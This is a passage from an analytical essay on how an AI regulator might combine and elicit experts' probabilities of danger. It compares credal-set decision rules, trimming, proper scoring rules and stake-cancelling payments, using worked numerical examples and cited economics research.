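Minimax regret is another compromise. Regret is how much more an action is expected to cost than the better action would have. If the probability of danger is p, the regret from allowing the system is 99p − (1 − p), or 100p − 1, wherever that is positive. The regret from restricting it is 1 − 100p, wherever that is positive. Across the credal set, the first is greatest at the highest report and the second at the lowest. To keep its greatest possible regret as small as it can, the regulator restricts when

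100 · p_high − 1 ≥ 1 − 100 · p_low,

which simplifies to

(p_high + p_low)/2 ≥ 1%.

The regulator therefore compares the midpoint of the set with the danger threshold. On the honest panel the midpoint is 2.55%, so the regulator restricts. The lowest report can't go below zero, so any report of 2% or more forces a restriction whatever the others report. Developers have a reason to shade only when the highest report is between 1% and 2%. If the highest report were 1.5%, a developer could get the system allowed by reporting less than 0.5%.

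This calculation measures regret against someone who knows the right prior. If the comparison is instead with someone who knows whether the system is dangerous, regret equals the loss from a mistake, because correct decisions cause no loss in this example. Minimax regret then gives the same decisions as Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

*Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) applies minimax regret to a decision-maker who also doesn't know what an adviser wants or what evidence it could produce. The best response is a quota that doesn't depend on what the adviser claims about its aims or evidence. For example, a regulator might approve a set share of the systems that developers submit. That could suit an office with thousands of routine applications, but it would hardly suit one that sees a few AI systems a year and fears a catastrophe from any of them.

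### When the set gives no answer

A more modest rule recommends an action only if it is at least as good as the alternative under every prior in the set. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, describe such a choice as one the decision-maker can convince others is right. For the panel of five, the rule recommends neither action, because some priors in the set are above the threshold and others are below it.

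When the rule doesn't settle the matter, the law's default determines what happens to the system. If developers may release a system unless the regulator objects, the system is released, and A can ensure this alone by reporting less than 1%, as under the lowest-report rule. If developers need approval first, the system stays restricted, and D or E can ensure this alone by reporting 1% or more, as under the highest-report rule. The party that prefers the default only has to prevent agreement, which is easy. Developers and advocates would therefore have good reason to fight over the default, and a developer might release its system before the review so that doing nothing leaves it on the market.

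Gilboa and colleagues show how worst-case choice can arise when the unanimity rule leaves a choice undecided. Their decision-maker prefers an option with a certain outcome unless every prior favours the uncertain one. Combining this preference with the unanimity rule and some consistency requirements produces Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. In the running example, neither action has a certain cost, because restriction costs something only if the system is safe. If delay cost 1 unit whether or not the system was dangerous, restriction would be the certain option. The regulator would then restrict whenever the highest report was at least 1/99, or about 1.01%, and the lowest report would no longer matter. Gilboa and colleagues call the preference for certainty a demanding assumption and acknowledge that many people find worst-case evaluation unreasonable.

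### Whether these rules amplify exaggeration

| Rule | Figure to compare with 1% | Honest panel | Who can settle the decision alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest report | 5% | restrict | anyone reporting 1% or more |
| Lowest report | 0.1% | allow | anyone reporting less than 1% |
| Worst expected cost | 4.95% | restrict | anyone reporting about 1.01% or more |
| Hurwicz, 20% on the highest report | 1.08% | restrict | anyone reporting 5% or more |
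| Minimax regret | 2.55% | restrict | anyone reporting 2% or more |
| Unanimity | none | no answer | anyone who likes the default and reports on its side of 1% |

These rules increase the effect of exaggeration by the party whose end of the set determines the decision, and remove the other side's reason to exaggerate. Under the highest-report rule, each point E adds raises the regulator's figure by a full point, compared with a fifth of a point under the mean, while A gains nothing by going lower. The Hurwicz rule and minimax regret in principle respond to both ends, but with a threshold of 1%, only advocates have much room to exaggerate.

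A similar problem arises when a single forecaster reports a whole credal set. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) point out in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that such a set can also be read as the collective report of several forecasters. A forecaster who knows that one member of the set will determine the decision can manipulate the decision by supplying that member. Singh and colleagues suggest that the decision-maker announce only the odds of using each of several rules, as part of a scheme that pays forecasters according to the outcome. Keeping the rule secret would do little by itself on a panel where A already knows that a low report can only help.

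Set-based rules also reward recruiting people with extreme views. A new report can widen the set at either end but can never narrow it. Adding twenty members who agreed with C would not change the decision under any rule in the table, but adding one with an extreme view could reverse it. Each camp would therefore look for the most extreme person the regulator might accept and try to keep the other camp's candidate out.

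Even an honest regulator can distort the decision by enlarging the panel. Suppose 10% of qualified experts sincerely put the danger at 1% or more, and the regulator picks its panel from them at random. Under the highest-report rule, a panel of five has a 41% chance of restricting the system, and a panel of 50 has a 99.5% chance. Under the lowest-report rule, a larger panel likewise makes release more likely. A developer might therefore ask for "broader consultation" under the lowest-report rule but oppose it under the highest-report rule.

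### Advising someone who fears the worst

Economists have written a great deal about advisers with a stake in the decision, but little about what such advisers tell a decision-maker who has a set of priors. *Expert-based Knowledge* (Colo 2021) presents the model closest to the regulator's problem. Colo knew of no earlier study of strategic communication about the probabilities in such a set. In the model, an expert knows the true probability of a bad state of the world, while the decision-maker knows only a range. The expert can send any message without penalty, and nobody can verify it. The decision-maker works out which probabilities in the range would have led the expert to send that message, then chooses how strictly to act based on the worst case among them.

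Suppose the decision-maker regards danger as the worse state even if they respond to it as well as possible. They then act on the highest probability of danger that the expert's message leaves open. This caution already moves the decision toward what an expert who wants slightly more restriction would prefer, so that expert gains less from exaggerating and can convey a good deal of information.

An expert who wants even slightly less restriction than the decision-maker can convey nothing. If the decision-maker believed a message that the danger was below 2%, and acted as if it were 2%, a developer who knew that the danger was 2.1% would send that message too, because they would prefer this response to the one a higher message would get. The message would then no longer mean "below 2%". The same reasoning applies to every other cutoff. A regulator who fears the worst therefore has no reason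 to act on A's low report, even if it is sincere.

Colo's other case, "divided science", arises when too much restriction and too little are comparable threats. In a simple version of his model, the decision-maker's ideal level of restriction, on a scale from 0 to 100, equals the probability of danger in per cent, and the expert's ideal is, say, 10 points higher. Under Colo's conditions, the expert can then convey at most whether the probability is below 10%, between 10% and 30%, or above 30%. The decision-maker responds with restriction levels of 10, 30 and 50. An expert who knows the danger is 90% likely cannot get the level above 50.

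If the decision-maker instead averaged over a prior that treated all probabilities as equally likely, the expert could convey only whether the probability was below or above 30%, but the higher message would lead to a level of 65. In this example, the worst-case rule makes moderate warnings more precise and severe warnings less effective.

Colo thinks this happened during the Covid-19 pandemic. Early on, decision-makers agreed that a deadly virus was the worst possibility, and experts who recommended drastic measures had great influence. Later, many decision-makers came to fear excessive restrictions as much as the disease, and those experts lost influence. This is an illustration that Colo did not test against data, and people had other reasons for growing tired of restrictions. The published version of the model, *Communicating about Confidence* (Colo, 2024), keeps the main result that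 aversion to uncertainty helps an expert convey probabilities that are bad news and makes it impossible to convey those that are good news.

Other models suggest that an adviser may benefit from being vague. In *Endogenous ambiguity in cheap talk*, Kellner and Le Quement (2018) let an adviser choose messages at random with odds that the listener doesn't know. They find that for every ordinary way the adviser can influence the listener, there is a vague one that is better for both. In *Modes of ambiguous communication*, they use a model with two states and two actions, which resembles a choice between restricting and allowing. They find that adding a little ambiguity about the state can give an adviser influence that clearly benefits the adviser. A developer that calls the danger "unlikely" may therefore have a strategic reason to avoid giving a number.

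Uncertainty among the reporters can make them more honest. *Network Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (2026) studies people who are unsure how a misreport would affect them. Those who give enough weight to the worst case report something close to the truth. That might help with a member who can't tell which direction of misreporting would benefit them, but most developers would have little doubt about the direction.

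None of these models includes both several advisers with opposing stakes and a regulator who applies a danger threshold to the ends of their range. The predictions about the panel of five therefore rest on arithmetic and on assumptions about what each member wants. An experiment like the one that compared means and medians in groups of five students, but with a worst-case rule, would be a cheap way to test them.

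### Admitting only the priors that the evidence permits

Defenders of credal sets would object that a regulator should build the set from the priors that the evidence permits, not from whatever priors people state. If the evidence rules out 50%, E can't put it back by reporting it. The theory supports this objection. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's work, the set represents how the decision-maker chooses, and Gilboa and colleagues note that it need not match any set of probabilities supplied from outside. Extreme reports become influential when the regulator includes them in the set.

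For AI systems, though, the evidence may rule out very little. Suppose the regulator finds 20 earlier systems it considers comparable, none of which turned out to be dangerous. It admits every rate of danger that would have given such a clean record at least a 5% chance. The highest admissible rate is then 13.9%, because 0.861 to the power of 20 is about 0.05. The lowest is zero, which would make a clean record certain. This set is wider than the honest panel's, and a worst-case regulator would restrict the system even if nobody had exaggerated. The regulator would need 299 comparable safe systems to bring the highest admissible rate below 1%.

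The parties would then argue about which rates belong in the set. A developer could say that 300 earlier systems are comparable, including modest chatbots, which would put the top of the set just under the threshold. An advocate could say that only the five most capable are comparable, which would raise the top to 45%. They could also argue about the cut-off. With 20 comparable systems, lowering it to admit rates that give the record at least a 1% chance raises the top from 13.9% to 20.6%. Gilboa and colleagues concede that what counts as hard evidence is "ultimately a subjective matter", and compare it to choosing a significance level for a statistical test.

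*Strategic communication of narratives* (2024) models this kind of persuasion. A biased sender knows which model of the data is true and offers the receiver an interpretation of the data. The receiver uses the message to narrow the set of possible models, then applies a rule for handling the remaining uncertainty. The sender never has to state a false probability, because it can influence the decision by changing which models the receiver keeps.

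Moving the dispute to which priors are admitted to the set still has an advantage, because critics can check a list of 300 systems one by one, which they can't do with a bare 0.1%.

American nuclear regulation offers a precedent for managing what goes into such a set. In the 1980s, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) each did a major study of earthquake hazards. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), both relied on expert assessments, and their average results differed significantly. The data often allowed several interpretations, and the NRC reports that experts' disagreements had led to disagreement about how strong a shaking engineers should design for at a given site. The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI then sponsored a seven-member committee, which set out a structured process for using expert assessments,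 with four levels of increasing complexity.

Agreeing on a procedure before the next numbers arrive is a sensible precaution against both gaming and honest disagreement. But the NRC describes the earlier problem as uncertain data and differing interpretations, so the case doesn't show that such a process can counter deliberate distortion.

### Trimming, limits and confidence

A regulator that still has to use the panel's reports can make it harder for one member to set either end of the set by dropping the highest and lowest reports, which leaves a set from 0.5% to 2%. Under the highest-report rule, D's 2% still leads to a restriction, but no member can now force one alone. Dropping two reports at each end leaves only C's 0.8%, which is the median. Each round of trimming moves the regulator from a worst-case rule toward the median and makes it less able to act on a correct warning from a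 minority.

On a larger panel, the regulator has to drop more reports. With the 50 honest experts, of whom about 10% put the danger at 1% or more, dropping one report at each end lowers the chance of a restriction under the highest-report rule only from 99.5% to 97%. Dropping ten at each end lowers it to below 1%.

*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) makes the best theoretical case for trimming. In its model, up to k experts are adversaries who know the truth, see everyone else's reports and can collude. The paper compares the regulator's error with that of an ideal forecaster who sees the honest reports and knows how the experts' information is related. If error is the absolute distance from the truth and adversaries are a small enough share of the panel, dropping the k highest and k lowest reports and averaging the rest minimizes the most by which the regulator's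 error can exceed the ideal forecaster's.

The proof requires honest experts to share a prior and to report one of two equally reliable signals, but the prior is what experts on a panel about AI danger disagree about. Guo and Kong find that a small group of adversaries can do serious damage when the range of information and reports is wider. The regulator also needs some idea of k. In the running example, four of the five members have a stake, and it is impossible to drop four reports from each end of a list of five.

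The regulator could instead limit the priors it accepts as plausible. If it accepts none above 5%, E can still force a restriction before the test under the highest-report rule. But evidence that favours safety by more than 5.2 to 1 would clear the system, and a pass on the imaginary test is strong enough. With a limit of 10%, a pass would not be enough. An advocate who persuaded the regulator to raise the limit from 5% to 10% might gain more than from any report, so advocates would lobby over the limit too.

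The regulator could also consider how confident it is in each prior, for example by using a narrow set of well-supported priors for minor decisions and a wider set for grave ones. Decisions about AI catastrophes are as grave as any, so the regulator would use the widest set, which includes the extreme reports.

The regulator could also move each report towards the median, and move it further the less it trusts the source. If it gives E's report a quarter of full trust, an honest 5% enters the set as 1.85%. But a member with the same rating who wants the top of the set to reach 1% can report 1.6% instead of 1%. Strategic members can offset the discount by exaggerating more, while honest ones lose influence.

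The regulator can make better use of what it knows about its members by requiring someone without a stake to support an extreme report. Laraki and Varloot restate a formula of Moulin's that lets a regulator set how high each group of members can push the result together. The regulator could decide that no group can raise the result above zero unless it includes C and at least one other member. The result is then either C's report or the highest report from the other four, whichever is lower. With the panel's honest reports, the result is 0.8%, so the regulator allows the system, and E can't change that by reporting 50%. If new evidence convinced C that the danger was 3%, E's honest 5% would be enough support for a restriction. No member can bring the result closer to their own belief by misreporting. But the regulator has to be right that C has no stake, and C would be as obvious a target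 for lobbying as under the median.

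## Paying for accuracy when the forecaster cares about the decision

C is easy to lobby partly because C loses nothing if the report is wrong. A regulator could change this by paying the panel for accuracy. This works well for forecasters who care only about the money. If a forecaster has a stake in the decision, the payment has to outweigh that stake, which at probabilities as low as 1% or 5% can take more money than most companies have.

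### Proper scoring rules

Suppose the regulator will eventually learn whether a system was dangerous. Let o equal 1 if it was and 0 if it was not, and let r be the reported probability. The quadratic score charges the forecaster k(o − r)², where k sets the scale. If the forecaster's belief is p, the expected charge is

k[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²] = k(r − p)² + kp(1 − p).

The report doesn't affect the last term, and the term before it is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so an honest report gives the lowest expected charge.

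The logarithmic score charges −k ln r if the system was dangerous and −k ln(1 − r) if it was safe. Honesty is again the best policy, and a false report raises the expected charge by

k[p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))].

The two scores differ most in their penalties for confident mistakes. If a system turns out to be dangerous, someone who reported a one-in-a-million chance of danger pays about k under the quadratic score and 13.8k under the logarithmic score. Someone who reported zero pays k under the quadratic score and owes an infinite amount under the logarithmic score.

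Both scores are strictly proper, so a forecaster who reports anything other than their belief does worse on average. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, point out that a flat $5 for every forecast is also proper, since lying gains nothing, but it gives no incentive to be accurate. The regulator can add a flat payment to a strictly proper score without changing the incentives, so that forecasters earn money on average instead of losing it.

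### The price of outweighing a stake

Now suppose the regulator's only adviser is a developer that believes the probability of danger is 5%. The regulator will allow the system only if the reported probability is below 1%, and the developer gains $1 billion if the system is allowed. The developer can get it allowed by reporting just under 1%, about four percentage points below what it believes.

Under the quadratic score, this lie costs 0.04² × k, or 0.0016k, in expectation, so k must reach $625 billion for the penalty to offset the $1 billion. Under the logarithmic score, the lie costs about 0.041k, so k must reach about $24 billion. The charges would then be as follows.

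| Score | Report | Charge if the system is dangerous | Charge if it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, k = $625 billion | 5% (honest) | $564 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Quadratic, k = $625 billion | just under 1% | $613 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Logarithmic, k = $24.2 billion | 5% (honest) | $72.6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Logarithmic, k = $24.2 billion | just under 1% | $111.5 billion | $0.2 billion |

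The sums are so large because the developer thinks the bad outcome has only a 5% chance. An extra charge that applies only in that outcome must be at least $20 billion for its expected cost to reach $1 billion.

Even these penalties deter only developers whose belief is 5% or more. A developer that believes 2% has to misstate its belief by only one percentage point, so deterring it would take a k of $10 trillion under the quadratic score or $256 billion under the logarithmic one. For a belief of 1.1%, the figures are $1 quadrillion and $20 trillion. No finite k deters every developer above the threshold, because the lie required shrinks toward zero as the belief approaches 1%, while the gain stays at $1 billion.

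However, a lie does less harm when the forecaster's true belief is close to the threshold. In the running example, wrongly allowing a system adds an expected loss of 100p − 1 units, which is 4 units if the belief p is 5% but only 0.1 if it is 1.1%.

Limited liability is a more serious problem. Suppose the developer is worth $20 billion. If the system proves dangerous, the developer owes $72.6 billion under the logarithmic score after an honest report and $111.5 billion after a false one. It can pay neither, so it loses $20 billion either way. If the system proves safe, the false report saves it about $1 billion in charges. The score now rewards the developer for understating the danger, on top of the $1 billion it gains from release.

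Large payments may also distort the report of a neutral member like C if that member dislikes risk. *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* (Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, 2012) proves that a risk-averse forecaster reports a probability closer to 50% than their belief. Doing so raises their payment if the outcome they consider unlikely happens and lowers it if the likely one does, which evens out their income. A risk-averse forecaster who thinks danger is unlikely therefore overstates its probability.

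Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller give an exact formula for the logarithmic score and a forecaster whose aversion to a given gamble doesn't depend on wealth. The forecaster reports the odds

(p/(1 − p))^(1/(1 + αk)),

where α measures risk aversion. If αk is 0.2, someone who believes 0.5% reports 1.2%, which is above the danger threshold.

For this kind of forecaster, a larger k makes the distortion worse. A regulator that raises the payments to outweigh A's stake may therefore lead C, whose honest estimate is 0.8%, to report more than 1%. For people who become less averse to proportional risks as the sums grow, larger payments reduce the distortion. One remedy is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize, as Tsakas does before offering his side bet, but then the prize has to be worth more than the stake.

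### Cancelling a stake the regulator knows

The regulator could also cancel a stake instead of outweighing it. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) describes a mayor choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. She asks the local weather forecaster, who is related to the hall's owner, for the chance of rain. If the mayor knows what the forecaster gains when she books the hall, she can pay a proper score and deduct that gain whenever she books it. Boutilier calls this a compensation rule and proves that every payment scheme that makes honesty optimal for such an expert has this form.

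In the developer's case, the regulator would charge $1 billion for release. The developer would then have nothing to gain from the decision, and even a tiny score would make honest reporting its best option. The developer wouldn't need to know the danger threshold, as long as it trusted the regulator to charge the right amount for whatever decision followed.

The regulator could also cancel the stake by paying the developer $1 billion whenever it restricts the system. Boutilier shows that an expert who is free to stay silent may require a payment like this, since they might otherwise say nothing and hope for the decision they want. A regulator that requires a report before release can charge the fee instead. Neither option is attractive for AI, because a fee equal to the developer's whole gain leaves it little reason to build the system, and paying for restricted systems would encourage people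 to submit dangerous ones. Boutilier recommends consulting experts whose interests match the decision-maker's, whose stakes are small, or whom the decision-maker can require to answer.

The regulator will rarely know the stake exactly. Suppose it charges $1 billion but the developer's true gain is $1.1 billion, leaving $0.1 billion uncancelled. With a quadratic score, the largest lie worth telling is the square root of the uncancelled stake divided by k. If k is $625 billion, that is 1.3 percentage points, so developers with beliefs up to about 2.3% would still report less than 1%. Halving the largest worthwhile lie requires quadrupling k, and reducing it to 0.1 points would take a k of $100 trillion. Boutilier derives general bounds of this kind.

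As Boutilier notes, a lie affects the decision-maker only if it changes the decision, so the regulator can do better by punishing misstatements severely only near the threshold where that happens. At the extreme, the score could have a single step at the threshold. A developer that reported less than 1% would receive 0.01M if the system proved safe and pay 0.99M if it proved dangerous. One that reported 1% or more would neither pay nor receive anything.

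A low report is then worth M(0.01 − p) on average, which is positive only if the developer's true belief p is below 1%. M must be $25 billion to outweigh a $1 billion stake when the developer's belief is 5%. The charge after a dangerous release is then $24.75 billion, compared with $111.5 billion under the logarithmic score. If a fee had already cancelled all but $0.1 billion of the stake, only developers with beliefs between 1% and 1.4% would still lie. But the regulator learns only whether the developer reported a belief above or below 1%, because this score treats 2% and 60% alike.

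### Making the most of a limited budget

Most regulators have a fixed budget for advice and don't know exactly what each adviser stands to gain, but they can still work out how much to expect advisers to shade their reports. Suppose that in the flood model of Wüthrich and colleagues, the city's spending rises by ℓ as its advisers' average report goes from zero to 100%. Each of n advisers faces a quadratic score with k = β/n, where β is the total budget for advice. Adviser i gains C_i for every dollar the city spends.

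Overstating the probability by x adds ℓx/n to spending, which is worth C_i · ℓx/n to the adviser, and costs βx²/n in expected score. The adviser does best by choosing

x = C_i · ℓ/(2β).

If all the advisers push in the same direction and their stakes add up to γ, the city's spending is off by

(γ/β) · ℓ²/(2n).

The adviser always gains by misstating the forecast at least slightly, because halving a small misstatement halves the benefit from influencing the decision but cuts the expected loss in payment to a quarter.

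Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no payment scheme can do much better, even if it also changes how the city turns reports into spending. For small stakes, some beliefs will produce a distortion of at least a constant times γ/β times the decision's "sensitivity", which measures how much the decision varies as advisers change their reports one after another. In the flood model, sensitivity is ℓ²/n, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, so the simple calculation has the right form.

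In one of their examples, the city spends $30 million plus $100 million times the average reported probability of a severe flood, and has $5 million to pay 20 advisers. An adviser who reports 90% receives about $125,000 if the flood comes and $50,000 if it doesn't. If one adviser also earns a dollar for every $1,000 the city spends, that adviser does best by overstating the probability by six percentage points. The lie adds $300,000 to the city's spending and leaves the adviser only $150 better off.

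The distortion falls as n rises only if the total stakes stay the same. If each new adviser has as large a stake as everyone else, γ grows in proportion to n and the advantage of a larger panel disappears. A regulator therefore gains from enlarging the panel only if the new members have less to win or lose than the existing ones.

A danger threshold is harder to protect from exaggeration than smooth spending, because the decision jumps. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that if the ideal decision jumps by an amount d, some beliefs will lead to an error of at least d/16, however large the budget and however small the stakes. If a release counts as 0 and a restriction as 1, the regulator could try to avoid the jump by restricting systems with some probability in between, but for some beliefs that probability would still be wrong by at least six percentage points. Boutilier had suggested that such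 random choice might restore honesty, but left the full analysis for later. The bound shows that it can't fully restore honesty if the regulator doesn't know the stakes.

For decisions that change gradually, Wüthrich and colleagues propose an "adaptive" payment rule that comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible result. It penalizes misreporting more heavily where reports affect the decision. If the city spent the minimum for every average below 20% and the maximum for every average above 40%, the rule would concentrate its incentives on reports that could affect spending between those levels. When spending rises in a straight line from zero to 100%, the rule is a quadratic score.

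The same rule prevents bribery altogether under some conditions. Suppose a construction company keeps 5% of the city's spending as profit and can offer advisers a share of it. With one adviser, a budget of $100 million would be enough to make every bribe unprofitable. With 20 advisers, $5 million would be enough, and with 100 advisers, $1 million would be. This works because the company has to pay the bribe on all the spending, including the $30 million that the city would spend anyway. The guarantee no longer applies if the city might spend nothing. For the same reason, it doesn't cover a regulator that may refuse release outright when a developer offers to pay its advisers for a release.

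Wüthrich and colleagues also simulated the rule for small loans, using data from 2021, when they lent about $80 each to 79 farmers in Uganda. They had first asked other villagers how likely each farmer was to repay, and 85% of the farmers repaid in full. The simulated lender earns 20% on a repaid loan and loses the whole amount otherwise, so lending the maximum to everyone earns 2 cents per dollar. With 500 advisers for each borrower, the adaptive rule earned 3.75 cents per dollar of the maximum loan, after paying the advisers. With ten advisers it earned 1.9 cents, but a lender that responded less strongly to the reports could still earn more than by lending the maximum to everyone.

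These results are weak evidence of how people with a stake in the decision behave. The simulation sets the budget high enough to make bribery unprofitable, then assumes that everyone reports honestly, and the villagers had not faced the adaptive rule. The study does show that honest advice can be worth its cost when a lender makes many similar loans and soon sees which ones fail. A regulator of AI systems does not make many similar decisions or get such quick feedback on them.

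### Asking for the stake as well as the forecast

If a regulator doesn't know the forecaster's stake in the decision and asks only for a probability, it has to tolerate some misreporting or ignore the answer. Cowgill (2026), in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, proves this in a model of a manager who wants her firm to expand. She knows both the probability that demand will be high and how much she would personally gain from the expansion. If her gain could be either of two amounts whatever her forecast, a scheme that asks only for the forecast can make honesty optimal only if her report has no effect on the chance of expansion.

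The proof compares two managers with the same forecast and different stakes. Under an honest scheme, they make the same report, face the same payments and get the same chance of expansion, so their expected payoffs differ by the difference in their stakes multiplied by that chance. Each manager is already making her best report, so a slight change in the forecast affects her expected payoff only by changing how likely the outcomes that trigger the payments are. This effect is the same for both managers, so the gap between their expected payoffs is the same at every forecast. Since the difference in their stakes is fixed, the chance of expansion must also be the same at every forecast.

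Unlimited payments would not help, even if the two stakes were almost equal. But the result rules out only exact honesty, so a regulator may still learn a good deal from a report it expects to be slightly distorted.

Cowgill's solution is to ask for the stake too. In his example, the firm gains 1 unit from expanding if demand is high and loses 1 if it is low. The manager reports her forecast p and her stake θ, and the firm expands if they add up to at least 1. If it expands and demand turns out to be low, she pays the firm 1 unit. Her expected payoff from expansion is

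θ − (1 − p) = θ + p − 1.

This is positive exactly when the rule would expand on an honest report, so she has no reason to lie about either number. With a forecast of 60%, a manager whose stake is 0.5 gets the expansion and expects to gain 0.1. A manager whose stake is 0.3 would expect to lose 0.1 from expanding, so she prefers to report honestly and not get the expansion. If all forecasts between zero and 100% and all stakes between −1 and 1 are equally likely, the firm earns 1/6 on average, as much as it could earn if it already knew the forecast.

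A regulator could copy this by charging a developer $100 billion if a released system proved dangerous. A developer that put the chance of danger at 0.5% would expect to pay $500 million, so it would want release if it stood to gain more than that. At 2%, it would need to gain more than $2 billion. The developer with $1 billion at stake would therefore seek release at 0.5% but not at 2%, provided it could pay the charge.

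Under this scheme, though, a developer that expected to gain $6 billion could release a system it believed was 5% likely to be dangerous. Cowgill's firm can let a manager with more to gain take a greater risk of low demand, because the manager's payment covers the firm's whole loss if that happens. A public regulator may not want larger private profits to justify greater danger to everyone else, especially if money can't make up for the harm.

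In other versions of the model, the firm has to pay the manager extra to report both numbers honestly, and it sometimes rejects profitable expansions to save on those payments. Learning her stake can be valuable even when the possible stakes are small, because the profit the firm could gain from knowing it falls more slowly than the range of possible stakes as that range narrows towards zero. If the range shrinks to a thousandth of its size, the profit falls only to about a hundredth of what it was.

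### When a restriction hides the outcome

Cowgill assumes that a market index records demand whether or not the firm expands. But a regulator that restricts an AI system may never learn whether the system would have been dangerous. Accuracy payments can then give experts a stake in the decision when they previously had none.

Suppose an expert with no stake in the system believes the probability of danger is 5%. The regulator offers $10,000 · [1 − (o − r)²], but can pay only if it releases the system and sees what happens. An honest report leads to a restriction and no payment, while a report of 0.9% leads to a release and a payment of about $9,500 on average. If the regulator instead charged experts for inaccuracy and paid no fee, they would have a reason to overstate the danger, because a restriction would spare them the charge.

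Othman and Sandholm (2010) study a decision-maker who always picks the action with the highest chance of success. They prove that no symmetric score (one that treats success and failure alike) gives a single expert the right incentives, and they construct an asymmetric score that does better. But when several traders revise a shared forecast in a market, a trader can always benefit from exaggerating.

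Chen and colleagues give a simple example of such a market. A company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance and wind a 40% chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only one third. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she did not improve the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance at all, the company chooses solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 of a unit for correcting the solar forecast. Her false claim leads the company to choose the investment she considers worse, even though she had no preference between the two.

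Chen and colleagues prove that a market can make honest forecasts about every action strictly optimal only if the decision-maker takes each action with positive probability. With a single expert, the same condition is necessary for almost all forecasts. The decision-maker must then divide each score by the probability it gave to the action it took. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be chosen and the less likely ones carry proportionally more marks.

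A regulator following this method might release one in every 1,000 systems that it would otherwise restrict, and multiply the score by 1,000 when it did. A payment of $10,000 would become $10 million. If the probability of danger were 5%, the expected loss from allowing the system would be 4 units higher than from restricting it, so the random releases would add only 0.004 units on average. At 50%, they would add 0.049. The average loss looks small, but the regulator would have to release a system it thought as likely as not to be dangerous because of a random draw. Few officials could defend that, and if experts doubted that the regulator would go through with it, the incentive would disappear.

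A regulator that needs only a good decision can ask for a recommendation instead. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result, knowing that the decision-maker will follow the recommendation. A quadratic score for the prediction would encourage the expert to recommend actions with predictable results, even if those results are bad. An adviser on AI danger could score perfectly by recommending a restriction and predicting that the restricted system would do no harm.

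Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the schemes that avoid this problem amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision-maker's results. In the running example, releasing a safe system gains 1 unit compared with restricting it, and releasing a dangerous one loses 99. An adviser with a share c would receive c after a safe release, pay 99c after a dangerous one and get nothing after a restriction. The expected value of recommending release is c(1 − 100p), which is positive only when p is below 1%. This is the single-step score again, with M = 100c, and calculating it never requires knowing the outcome of a restricted system.

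The decision-maker can learn more by offering additional shares at rising prices. The expert buys until the next share costs more than they think it is worth, so the price at which they stop reveals the result they expect from the recommended action. If the adviser recommended release, the regulator could use that price to work out the adviser's probability of danger, but if the adviser recommended restriction, the regulator would know only that the adviser considered the system too dangerous to release. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that when there are several experts, none should be able to sell shares short, since that would let them profit from a bad result.

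Their experts have no stake in the decision. A developer with a belief of 5% and $1 billion to gain from release would keep recommending release unless it held a share with c of at least $250 million.

Experimenters face a related problem when they ask people how confident they are in a choice. Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, describe a student who isn't sure of the right answer to a multiple-choice question but knows that one answer is wrong. The student may choose that answer on purpose, then collect a payment for confidently predicting that it is wrong. They show that the experimenter can ask what payoff the student expects without distorting the choice, but often can't do the same when asking for the probability that the choice was correct. A regulator that paid a developer's engineers both to choose a safeguard and to predict its performance would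 have to choose its question with similar care.

### Scoring an interval

The scores so far require a single probability. An expert who can say only that the danger is between 0.1% and 5% would have to invent a more precise number to be scored. The regulator might prefer to score the interval itself, as a credal set, but Singh and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule can make an honest interval strictly the best report. They require an honest interval to score at least as well as any other report under every probability inside it, and any rule that meets this condition must pay the same whatever the forecaster reports.

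Someone who knows nothing about the danger holds the interval from zero to 100%. For honesty to be best under every probability in that interval, reporting it must pay at least as much as any other report, whether the system is dangerous or safe. Someone who firmly believes 2% would then earn at least as much by reporting "zero to 100%", so their honest report can be best only if the two reports pay the same. The same reasoning applies to narrower and wider intervals, so the payments cannot reward information. Singh and colleagues cite several earlier impossibility results, including work by Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler on how scores can reward false precision.

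Singh and colleagues get around this with the scheme mentioned earlier, in which the decision-maker announces only the odds of using different rules. Here each rule weights the two ends of the interval differently, and the decision-maker draws one after receiving the report. The forecaster receives a fixed fee plus a share of the decision-maker's results. If the decision-maker always used the midpoint, a forecaster could report the midpoint alone and earn the same. Because any of the weights might be drawn, both ends of the interval can affect the decision and therefore the payment.

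This works less well when the regulator can only restrict or allow a system. The report affects the payment only through the decision, so two intervals that always lead to the same decision always earn the same payment. With a danger threshold of 1%, for example, the intervals from zero to 5% and from 0.5% to 3% both lead to a restriction only when the upper end has a weight of 20% or more, so the forecaster has no financial reason to report one rather than the other. A regulator with more possible responses, such as different limits on how many people may use the system, could distinguish more intervals.

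The random weights also don't remove the incentive to misreport that comes from having a stake in the decision. A developer that gained from release could lower both ends of its reported interval, which would make release more likely whatever weight the regulator drew.

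## Eliciting priors about events that may never be scored

The payments for accuracy described so far require someone to eventually learn whether a system was dangerous. That may take decades for the prior that matters most, the probability of an AI catastrophe. At 5% interest, $1,000 payable in 2100 is worth about $27 today, so a forecaster has little reason to work for it.

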